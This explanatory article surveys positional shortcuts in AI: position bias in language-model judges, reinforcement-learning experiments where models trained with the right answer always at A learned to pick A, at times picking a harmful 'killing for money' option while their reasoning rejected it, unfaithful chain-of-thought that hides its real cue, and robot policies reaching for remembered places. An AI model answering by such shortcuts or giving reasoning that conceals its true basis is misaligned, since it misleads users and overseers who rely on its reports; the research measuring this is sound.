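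Two recent results on position bias in the newest judges seem to conflict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tests, but some in every typed decision model, a cheaper kind of judge that gives no explanation. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), models judged answers with and without advertising. Swapping the order of the answers changed 20% to 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 12% to 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, depending on the quality being judged. Those rates include verdicts that would have changed even without a swap, and allowing ties gave verdicts more ways to change.

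The effect of order also depends on the content of the answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two identical answers, and they declared a tie in both orders. Order affected the verdict only when one answer contained what looked like a citation, so a check with identical texts would have missed the problem.

None of these experiments shows where the judges' preferences came from, but in some data used to train or test judges, correct answers appear more often in some positions than others. RewardBench, for instance, stores every correct answer in the first position, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order before using it.

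### Training with the right answer always at A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a retraining comparison of this kind. The researchers converted problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, into questions with four options. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong answers for each, based on typical mistakes. This gave 1,266 training questions, which the researchers used in two versions. The right answer was always at A in the biased version and was shuffled over the four letters in the unbiased version, with everything else the same.

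The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained most of them three times with different random seeds. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the models for choosing the right letter and using the required format, but not for sound reasoning or for choosing the option that their reasoning supported.

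Training had three stages. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The first stage may have encouraged the shortcut, because the models could not work through the arithmetic in writing but could earn full reward by always answering A.

The test had 135 new problems, each with the right answer in a random position. After unbiased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 67% and answered A on 33%. After biased training, it was right on 26% and answered A on 99%. That accuracy is close to the 25% a model would score by always answering A if the right answers were evenly spread across the options. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

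The larger Qwen2.5 models received the same rewards but kept their high accuracy and answered A at normal rates. Size alone does not explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B took the shortcut. GRPO changes a model only when some of its answers to a question earn more than others, so a model that already solves nearly every problem has little to gain from a new rule. That might explain the resistant models, but Mishra and colleagues caution that a model's accuracy before training does not reliably predict how susceptible it is.

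The models answered A more often as training went on, and models trained on shuffled answers did not show the same rise, so the preference was learned. It is still unclear whether the models learned to choose the letter A or the first option, because A labeled the first option in every training question and the experiment did not shuffle the letters.

Every rewarded answer was correct, so this is a positional shortcut rather than reward hacking, the term used in the paper's title. Mishra and colleagues compare it to a game-playing agent that kept running to the end of the level after its coin was moved elsewhere.

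Some models also applied the rule to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 50 MMLU questions, ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A on 72% to 80% of the questions, depending on the seed, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. In one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the share of A answers rose from 34% to 82%. Each question counts for two percentage points, so only large differences are informative. The researchers treat the test as an indication of the direction of the effect.

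An answer key this uneven would be easy to notice, but milder skews can arise unintentionally. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that models writing multiple-choice questions place the right answer unevenly. In two of the tasks, Llama models preferred A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all models used D too rarely. Human examiners also place answers unevenly. In Ovcharov's exam, the right answer was at A in 28.9% of the questions and at D in 21.5%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions also pick up patterns tied to the number of options.

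### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong letter

After biased training, the models' written reasoning was often right even when their answers were wrong, so the training had not destroyed their ability to calculate. One problem was to find how much more juice box C costs than box B, given the prices of three boxes. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that C cost $11 and B cost $9, a difference of $2. The option "2" was at D, but the model answered A, which was "3".

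Mishra and colleagues use the term reasoning-answer decoupling for cases where the written reasoning reaches the right answer but the model selects a wrong option. They measured it in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct result, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the reasoning with a verified solution and judged whether it supported the right answer. The table shows the percentage of test items that each method counted as decoupled, averaged over the training runs.

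| Model | Unbiased: number | Unbiased: judge | Biased: number | Biased: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 11.4 | 28.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.7 | 31.1 | 9.9 | 26.9 |

For Qwen2.5-3B after biased training, the program counted 19% and the judge 66%. The program is stricter because it accepts reasoning only if the last number is the right result. If the model had found the difference of 2 dollars and then added that box C costs 11, the program would have recorded a failure. The judge could accept that reasoning, but it might also accept an argument that starts well and never reaches the answer.

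The results for Gemma-3-1B suggest that the judge sometimes overcounts decoupling. It counted 31% of items as decoupled after unbiased training, which did not favor A. The rise from unbiased to biased training is therefore more informative than the level after biased training. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's figure rose by 60 percentage points. A model that always answers A gets about three quarters of these items wrong, so its decoupling rate could not exceed about 75%. If Qwen2.5-3B had always answered A, its reasoning would have been right in nearly nine out of ten errors according to the judge, and in about a quarter according to the program.

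The true rate probably lies between the two estimates, but either method can distinguish a model that cannot do the arithmetic from one that does it correctly and then answers A. Accuracy gives both models the same score. The measure is useful only for models that can solve the problems, though. The smallest models rarely reached the right answer in their reasoning, so there were few cases in which correct reasoning could be followed by the wrong letter.

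### A harmful option at A and at B

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. They sampled 50 answers from each model with the harmful option at A and 50 with it at B. A model that had come to favor the harmful content would choose it in either position, while one that answers by position would choose it only at A.

After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of answers when killing was option A and in none when it was option B. The original model chose it in 4% of answers, and the model with unbiased training in none. The biased model was therefore choosing by position rather than content. In one answer, it chose killing and then wrote that killing was morally reprehensible and should never be considered as a career.

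The effect was much weaker in other models. Qwen2.5-3B chose the harmful option at A in 26% of answers, and most of the larger models stayed near zero. The 84% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 92%, but this covers only repeated answers to this one prompt and does not indicate how often the model would make a harmful choice on others.

### Retraining on shuffled answers

Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for 200 more steps on the shuffled questions to see whether they could unlearn the rule. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on the arithmetic test, with its decoupling rate falling from 66% to under 1% according to the judge. The rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell only from 43% to 25%, with large differences between runs.

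The models recovered less on questions unlike those in training. Two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no lower than before the extra training. Two runs of Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 76% and 72%. On the career question, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of answers when that was option A. Someone who checked only arithmetic accuracy could therefore think a model was repaired when it still followed the rule elsewhere. The experiment does not establish whether more steps, or shuffled questions from more subjects, would have stopped the models from following the rule on these questions.

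These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might produce a different pattern. With 135 test items, an accuracy of 67% in a single run is uncertain by about plus or minus eight points. The correlation was also perfect, and Mishra and colleagues did not try weaker ones. RoBERTa learned a shortcut from a partial correlation in the experiments on review length, but it is a different kind of model and was trained differently. It is therefore still unknown how skewed an answer key must be before reinforcement learning teaches a language model to prefer A.

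### The same pattern in a prompt

*Language models don't always say what they think* (Turpin et al., 2023) had reported a similar failure without any training. According to the summary by Mishra and colleagues, Turpin and co-authors put solved examples in the prompt, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to answer A to the new question, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The reasoning they generated supported A without mentioning the pattern.

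A pattern in a prompt affects only the answers to that prompt, while a rule learned through rewards stays in the weights and can affect answers to unrelated questions. The models' reasoning also failed differently in the two experiments. In the prompt experiment, the models argued for the wrong answer they gave and did not mention that they chose it for its position. In the training experiment, the reasoning often supported the right answer, but the model gave a letter that contradicted it. A check for mismatches between reasoning and answer would therefore miss the failures in the prompt experiment, although those models also chose A because of its position.

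Models that write long reasoning before they answer still have this problem. Mishra and colleagues cite Young (2026), who gave such models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds reasoning that conceals a systematic bias even with ordinary prompts that have no planted cue. Such reasoning was less common in models trained to reason at length, but still occurred.

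## Agents and robots that go to a remembered place

Mishra and colleagues compared their always-A models to a game-playing agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and co-authors. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent could not memorise one route. But in training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent would have earned the same reward by heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

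The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it often ran past the coin on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still tended to go to that corner.

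Both agents followed positional shortcuts, although neither needed to store the coordinates of a place. In CoinRun, the agent only needed to keep moving right. It could cross whole levels, so it is unlikely to have missed the coin because it could not reach it. Lack of ability is harder to rule out for robots, which may fail at a new place because they never learned to move there.

### Fixed layouts in LIBERO

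A robot policy is a program, here a neural network, that chooses a robot's movements. Vision-language-action models are policies that receive camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Developers usually train them to imitate a collection of demonstrations, using the demonstrated movements as labels are used in classification. A positional shortcut can arise if the arm's destination hardly varies.

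Objects' starting positions hardly vary within each task in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and success criteria as the training tasks, and differ only slightly in where the objects start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *MANIPSCOPE* over the 50 starting states that come with each task. In the Object suite, the starting position of the object to be picked up varies by at most 1.9 cm. The typical range is about 3 cm in the Spatial and Goal suites and 5 cm in LIBERO-10, the suite of longer tasks.

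The Object suite's ten tasks name ten different objects, but the target always sits in one of two places. A policy can therefore learn which place to reach for when given each name, without learning what any of the objects looks like. A robot with its cameras covered that repeated the average demonstrated movement for each instruction would still bring its hand within about 2 cm of the target. Since the test scenes share these positions, a high score cannot show whether a policy looks for the object.

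### When objects trade places

Zhou and colleagues extended LIBERO by changing the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, and π0 and π0.5, two generations of a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They report that such models have success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO.

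When objects traded places, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on all four suites. Li and colleagues report that the benchmark's leaderboard lists π0.5 at between 8% and 38%, depending on the suite, so the LIBERO-PRO abstract's statement that performance collapses to 0.0% is not true of every model. π0.5 did best on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one layout and only the instruction tells the robot which task to do. This setup may have helped π0.5, but OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on the same suite.

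The researchers also moved the target object increasing distances from its usual position. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded at shifts up to about 0.4. Even after small shifts, the arm tended to move towards the object's old position, although the object was visible elsewhere.

In other tests, the researchers took the salad dressing out of the scene, and the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot picked up the soup. The robot also made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

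Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts, but some of their observations support this better than others. When the target is missing, there is no correct movement, and a policy trained only on successful demonstrations has had no examples of doing nothing. When the instruction is meaningless, the familiar scene may be enough to indicate the task, whether the robot then finds the object by sight or from memory. Movement towards the object's old position is better evidence, because the robot could have seen that the object was elsewhere. However, they report this finding qualitatively and do not count how often it happened.

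Two other extensions of LIBERO produced similar results. LIBERO-Plus varies the camera, lighting, background, sensor noise, wording, layout and the robot's starting posture, and also tests blank instructions and changed goals. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus attributes the models' behaviour to fixed mappings from vision to action. Training on altered scenes made a model more robust.

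LIBERO-CF puts the robot in a scene it was trained on and gives it a different instruction that it could carry out there. It records whether the robot touches the object named in the new instruction, so it can detect a correct choice even if the grasp fails. The policies tended to perform the task they had learned in that scene. To check whether the learned task explained the errors, the researchers removed the objects that belonged to it.

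### Wrong target or missing skill

After an object moves, a robot may fail because it heads for the old place, or because it heads for the right place but can't grasp the object there. A robot trained by imitation learns movements only around the places in the demonstrations, and a new place can require a different approach, wrist angle or grip. Either problem can lead to a low success rate.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell from success rates whether a robot is finding an object or going to a remembered place. The researchers gave the policy π0.5 one demonstration of each of ten long LIBERO tasks, then let it practise by trial and error. On five of the tasks, its average success rate was 38.9% after the demonstration and 88.7% after practice. When the researchers swapped the positions of two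 objects in the scene, both averages fell to 0%.

Kowshik and colleagues suggest that a changed placement can require a new manipulation strategy, which a policy can hardly infer from one demonstration and practice around it. They gradually widened the range of starting positions during practice, and under shifts of up to 20 cm the policy then recovered most of the performance of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. This result fits the missing-skill and shortcut explanations equally well, because wider practice gives the policy experience in more places and also weakens the link between a task and a place.

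Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing the instruction while leaving every object in place. If the robot can already pick up an object from the newly named place, a lack of skill can't explain why it goes elsewhere. Researchers can also record which object the robot moves first, which shows its choice even if it later drops the object.

Li and colleagues tested the vision-language-action models π0.5 and StarVLA in LIBERO's Object suite. They changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene. The table shows how often the robot moved the named object first.

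| Place of the named object | π0.5 | StarVLA |
|---|---|---|
| The scene's usual target place | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The other place that held targets in training | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| A place that never held a target | 49 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

The policies did use the instruction, since they switched between the two target places when the name changed. If the milk was at the left-hand target place in its own training task but now sits at the back of the table, a policy that has learned "milk" as a position will go to the left-hand place and pick up whatever is there. π0.5 did this in 295 of the 400 runs in the last row, and StarVLA did it in 391. A robot that ignored the name and chose between the two target places at random would do it in about 200.

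This is the most direct evidence that these policies had learned names as positions, and it explains why both could score at least 99% with the original instructions. The evidence is limited because the researchers counted visits to the name's usual place only after they had seen the results. The demonstrations also contained no grasps at the other places, so the policies may not have learned any movement for reaching them. A policy that can produce only two movements will make one of them even if it recognises the object correctly, so the fact that the arm never tried to grasp the named object does not show that the policy failed to recognise it.

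### The same starting state under different instructions

RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with a two-armed robot, is a better test of the missing-skill explanation. In its block tasks, each block can start anywhere in a 56 by 13 cm area, so a policy cannot succeed by remembering one place. ManipScope, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, takes policies trained on the ordinary RoboTwin demonstrations and tests them in 48 new scenes built from familiar objects and skills.

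The researchers chose ten scenes in which the robot had to pick one of two, three or four objects. They ran each starting state once for every object and changed only the instruction, so with a red, a green and a blue block on the table, the robot was told to pick up a different colour in each of three runs. They counted an object as chosen if it was the first to move by at least 5 cm. A state counted as a success only if the robot followed every instruction.

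A policy with a fixed preference can't pass this test. If it always takes the red block, for example, it follows only one of the three instructions and fails the state. A policy that picks at random has a 1/4 (25%) chance of following both instructions in a two-object scene, a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of following all three with three objects, and a 1/256 (0.4%) chance of following all four with four. The average over the ten scenes is 16%.

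Ten policies followed every instruction on 39 of 1,000 states, or 3.9%. They did worse than the random chooser because they moved the same object first under every instruction on 68% of the states, while a random chooser would do that on 33%. These totals exclude two of the twelve policies tested, one because it takes task names instead of ordinary instructions and the other because it almost never completed the training tasks.

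To check that the instructions were clear and the tasks possible, Li and colleagues also tested an agent based on GPT-6, a general-purpose language model that controls the robot through tools. It followed every instruction on 44 of 50 states, or 88%. This result rules out impossible or ambiguous instructions as the main cause of the policies' failures. It does not show why they failed, because the agent differs from the policies in training, size and how it controls the robot.

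The policies' success in a scene therefore depended largely on whether the instruction named the object they preferred. All twelve averaged 77.0% success in a scene where the target was the smaller of two blocks and 1.2% in one where it was the block on a plate. When the researchers changed which block was the target in the first scene, the ten policies moved the smaller block first in 89 of the 100 runs where it was the target, but moved the larger block first in only 8 of the 100 runs where the larger one was.

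#### Evidence that the skill was there

A policy can struggle in a new scene for reasons other than the instruction, so the researchers repeated the test on unmodified training tasks, using six policies whose success rates agreed with published figures. When told to pick up the blue block, five of the policies never moved it first in 100 runs. They moved the red block first in 99 of those runs. The same five had completed these tasks in at least eight of ten runs when given the ordinary training instructions, so they could handle the blocks in these scenes.

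A task with blocks of three sizes gave a similar result. When told to pick up the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of these runs, they went on to arrange all the blocks by size, as in training.

The policies had also mastered most of the skills that the new scenes required. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in at least 70% of their runs. Excluding every policy-scene pair where the policy clearly lacked a required skill lowered the share of states in which every instruction was followed from 3.9% to 3.1%, so a lack of skill is not the main explanation.

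One policy, Motus, generates a video predicting what will happen next along with the robot's movements. In a separate experiment, 77 of its 80 predicted videos clearly showed which object the arm would approach. The arm later touched that object in all 77 cases, and in 46 of them it was the wrong one. The wrong choice was therefore already present in the prediction and was not caused by inaccurate arm movement.

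Li and colleagues also had the GPT-6 agent choose the target for a policy called DM0.5. The agent moved the open gripper to the named object, and DM0.5 then took over. In each of three scenes, DM0.5 alone had followed every instruction in none of the ten states. With the agent, it did so in seven, six and three of them. The researchers conclude that DM0.5 could do much of the task once something else selected the target. However, the agent also did part of the movement by bringing the gripper to the object.

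#### A preference for an object

In the RoboTwin training tasks, the policies moved the red or the smallest block first wherever it was, so their failures are not evidence that robots go to a remembered place. The program that generated the demonstrations had always handled that block first. Each task also had a single goal, so the policies could choose the right block without using the instruction. With an empty instruction, the six policies moved the red block first in 110 of 120 runs.

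The cue is the block's colour or size, so this is a shortcut but not a positional one. In LIBERO's Object suite, the robot responded to an object's name by going to a particular place, regardless of what was there. A low ManipScope score alone does not distinguish the two shortcuts, because within one starting state the same object is always in the same place. Distinguishing them also requires changing where the objects are.

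The demonstrations made the preference more likely but not inevitable. π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs when asked to. In the new scene with three colours, it followed all the instructions on six of ten states, and the policy LingBot-VA did so on all ten. In the size task, the order of handling may not be the only cause, because the smallest block could also be the easiest to grasp. The researchers did not retrain any policy with a different order, and they cannot tell whether a robot that took the wrong object ignored the instruction or misidentified the objects.

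### Systems that lose less when objects move

By late 2026, some systems lost much less performance than the earlier policies when LIBERO's objects changed places. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that can read images. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. Before each movement, the model takes in the camera images, reasons in writing and outputs the next position and orientation of the robot's hand. Conventional control software then works out how to move the joints.

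Huang, Zhang and Xie (2026), in *PREM*, kept π0.5 and gave it a visual memory. Their system predicts what the cameras will show next and compares the prediction with what they do show. It updates its memory most strongly in the parts of the image where the prediction was furthest off. Both papers compare their results with π0.5 on the position changes from LIBERO-PRO:

| System | Standard LIBERO | Positions changed | π0.5 with positions changed, as given in the same paper |
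|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 74.4% | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| PREM | 98.7% | 43.1% | 25.7% |

The two papers give π0.5 the same score on standard LIBERO, 96.9%, but different scores for the changed positions. Tang and colleagues did not run π0.5, and their 20.8% is the average of the results that Zhou and colleagues published for the four suites. Huang and colleagues report 25.7% as their baseline. Each system is therefore best compared with the baseline in its own paper, since a difference of a few points between papers may come from the evaluation rather than the policy.

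PREM gained most on the Object suite, where its success rate was 67.4% compared with 16.2% for π0.5. If π0.5 had learned to treat names as positions there, PREM relied on that rule much less. Averaged over the four suites, though, PREM still failed in more than half of the runs with changed positions, a weakness that its near-perfect score on the standard test does not reveal.

The reasoning model lost 16.9 points when objects changed places, while π0.5 lost 76.1. Tang and colleagues also gave the robot a new task in a familiar scene, without moving anything. The reasoning model succeeded in 57.4% of runs. π0.5 succeeded in only 0.75%, because it tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. Changes that left the original movement correct affected π0.5 much less. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly alters what the cameras see, π0.5 lost 11.2 points and the reasoning model lost 12.2.

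These results fit a policy that repeats learned movements, but they don't establish why the reasoning model does better. The researchers suggest that it does better because it reasons about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. But the two systems also control the arm differently. A model that outputs a hand position can reach a new place by giving different coordinates, which the control software turns into arm movements. A missing skill is therefore less of an obstacle for such a model, whether or not it reasons well.

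This model also practised in fixed layouts, but they did not force it into a shortcut. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded it for moving to a remembered place as readily as for moving by sight, just as it rewarded the answer A in the multiple-choice experiment. The model's later success on other robots also suggests that it had learned more than LIBERO's positions. After training only on LIBERO, it completed 7 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled, while the original model completed none.

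### Objects that move during a task

The tests so far change the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes it while the arm is already approaching an object. The study ran 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of trials. Both trials in a pair begin with exactly the same movements, and then the scene changes in only one of them, so the difference in success measures the effect of the change.

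Moving the target or its destination lowered success by 21.2 to 52.4 percentage points, depending on the policy, with a drop of 24.2 points for π0.5. Changes in lighting or background and the sudden appearance of extra objects lowered it by 1.2 to 16.2 points. Changes to the camera view and sensor noise were often as harmful as moved objects, lowering success by 13.3 to 49.7 points.

A robot that reaches for the old position here may be acting on what it saw a moment earlier rather than on a place it learned in training. Many policies plan several movements at once and carry out some of them before observing the scene again. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of movements between observations on 800 of the pairs, and the changes lowered success at every setting, so outdated plans cannot fully explain the failures. The robots may still be relying on object positions learned in training,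 or they may be unable to correct a movement halfway through. Success rates alone cannot show which, because either problem would lower them.

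## How positional shortcuts are detected

To show that a network uses a positional shortcut, researchers have to change the position while keeping the content the same, and find that the network's answer changes. Two easier checks help them decide where to look, but don't establish that the network uses position. A position-only baseline shows whether position predicts the label in the data, and a probe shows whether the network's activations contain information about position.

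### Cues in the data

*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* describes a content-blind baseline that classifies tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. The paper attributes this accuracy to radiologists' judgement in choosing which two-dimensional slices to include. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises tumours, though the baseline does not show that any other model relies on the choice of slices.

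A comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrates why the baseline cannot answer that question. They examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 types of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. A deep convolutional network had an average precision of 81.6% on horses, and a classifier using Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small local patterns, had 80.5%. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without.

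The Fisher vector classifier and the network had nearly the same score, and the tag was available to both as a cue, but only the older Fisher vector classifier used it. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier classify the car as a horse.

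The paper gives two reasons why the Fisher vector method relied on the tag more than the network did. The method computes separate features for eight areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same area. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so it had better features for recognising the animal. The shortcut is only partly positional, because the tag is also a piece of text.

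### Location in the activations

Probes in earlier experiments could read location from networks trained on ordinary photographs, but this does not show that the networks used it. Suppose a network's last layer receives one number for an object's shape and another for its height in the image, and computes the output as 3 × shape + 0 × height. A probe on that layer would read the height perfectly, but moving the object up or down would not change the output. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too simple to read location information that is present.

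Concept activation vectors test whether a property that can be read from a network's activations also affects its output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Researchers collect images with and without the property and train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The researchers then move the activations along that direction and measure how the output changes. In the example, moving along the height direction has no effect, while each unit moved along the shape direction changes the output by three. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, but the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces.

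### Changing position and content separately

The most direct intervention is to move the content and measure how much the network's output changes. A translation-sensitivity map records this change for each distance and direction an object can be shifted. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) reports that earlier work using these maps found that training on shifted images affected sensitivity more than the number of pooling layers or the filter size did.

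Kayhan and van Gemert measured sensitivity to position by shifting each photograph diagonally by two random distances of up to 64 pixels and checking whether the network's two predictions matched. With ordinary zero padding, a ResNet-18's predictions matched for 86.4% of pairs. Adding a blur that reduces aliasing raised this to 88.3%, so some of the disagreement did not come from the image border. A prediction that changes after a shift shows that the network is sensitive to position, but the network is using a positional shortcut only if the changes also follow the correlation in the training data. In the Red-Green task, a network that relies on height should switch from class 1 to class 2 when the blocks move from top to bottom.

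Researchers can also change the padding but not the image, or reverse the correlation between position and label. The most informative design pairs every type of content with every position, so that the effects of content and position can be measured separately. The matched and reversed Red-Green tests together form such a design. The table gives the percentage of images that the network with zero padding assigns to class 1 ("red on the left"), assuming its accuracy is the same for both classes.

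| True order | Blocks near the top | Blocks near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Green on the left | 91.6 | 0.2 |

Moving the blocks from bottom to top raises the share of class 1 answers by 91.4 percentage points, while changing the order of the colours raises it by 8.2 points. The robot experiments that changed the instruction but left every object in place also varied only one factor.

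*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 survey paper, describes tests that change one or a few causal factors while holding everything else constant. This is easy with coloured blocks but harder with text length, because shortening a review removes words that may express an opinion. A drop in accuracy may then come from the lost content.

### An estimate from the Red-Green scores

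The matched and reversed scores also allow a rough estimate of how many decisions follow position. Suppose a network decides a share s of the images purely by height. It decides the rest purely by the order of the colours, which it judges correctly with probability a. Height gives the right answer on every matched image and the wrong answer on every reversed one, so

matched accuracy = s + (1 − s)a

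reversed accuracy = (1 − s)a.

The difference between the two accuracies is s. For the network with zero padding, s = 0.998 − 0.084 = 0.914, and a = 0.084/0.086 ≈ 0.98. By this estimate, the network classified about 91% of the images by height and was nearly always right on the rest.

This calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Kayhan and van Gemert. It assumes that s and a are the same in both tests and that every decision follows a single cue. A real network may instead add up evidence from both cues. If height contributed 3 points to the score and colour order contributed 1, height would determine the decision whenever the two conflicted. The network would be 100% accurate on the matched test and 0% accurate on the reversed one, so s would be 1 even though colour order affected every score.

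The value of a is also unreliable when s is close to 1. The network with valid convolution scored 100.0% and 0.2%, so the estimate of a would rest on about two images in a thousand. With circular padding, both scores were 73.7%, which gives s = 0 and a = 0.737. This means the network gained nothing from the planted correlation, but it could still be sensitive to position.

Outside artificial datasets, position rarely predicts the label perfectly. If the position rule is right on a share q of the matched examples and wrong on the same share of the reversed ones, the two accuracies differ by s(2q − 1), where s is the share of examples on which the model follows the rule. With q = 0.75, a gap of 30 percentage points would correspond to s = 0.6.

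### From the output back to the pixels

These interventions require a suspected cue. Relevance maps can help researchers find one. A relevance map, or heatmap, shows how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output f(x) for an image among its pixels so that the relevances add up to the output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

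The calculation starts at the output and works back layer by layer. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually its activation multiplied by the weight between them. Suppose the output for "aeroplane" is 10, with 6 from neuron A and 4 from neuron B. Neuron A gets three quarters of its input from the border of the image and one quarter from the centre, while neuron B gets half from each. The border's relevance is then 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 = 6.5 and the centre's is 3.5, which add up to the output of 10.

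Relevance can be negative when part of an image counts against the class. For the aeroplane network, the researchers used a version of the rule that gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of −1. The total relevance stays the same, but its distribution over the pixels depends on these weights.

Relevance maps work best for cues that occupy their own pixels, such as padding or a copyright tag. In the Red-Green task, a network has to detect the blocks before it can respond to their height, so the map would probably highlight the blocks whether the network relied on their height or their colour order. A map that highlights the right object therefore does not rule out a positional shortcut.

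### Grouping relevance maps

Looking through thousands of maps is slow, and a person may overlook a pattern that appears in only a few. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group maps that look alike. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same size. For PASCAL VOC, the researchers summed the relevance within the cells of a 20 by 20 grid.
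3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it and use the links to find groups.
4. Look for signs of clearly separated groups, and have a person inspect them.

The third step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps, and D contains each map's total link strength on its diagonal. L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are completely separate groups. If four maps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

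Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a link of strength 0.1 joins one map from each pair, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable. They also drew the maps as points on a plane, with similar maps close together.

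For the Fisher vector classifier, the analysis found four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two on the copyright tag, one in portrait and the other in landscape images. The tag dominated the relevance maps even though it covers only a few pixels. Grouping the photographs themselves did not isolate it, because photographs with similar scenes and colours ended up together.

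### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which did not use the copyright tag. The network required square inputs, but most photographs are wider than they are tall. The researchers scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the rest of the square by repeating the photograph's edge pixels, and cropped out squares of 227 by 227 pixels. A 4:3 photograph shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels and needs 64 rows of padding. If these are split evenly between the top and bottom, the central crop contains about 35 of them, or 15% of its area.

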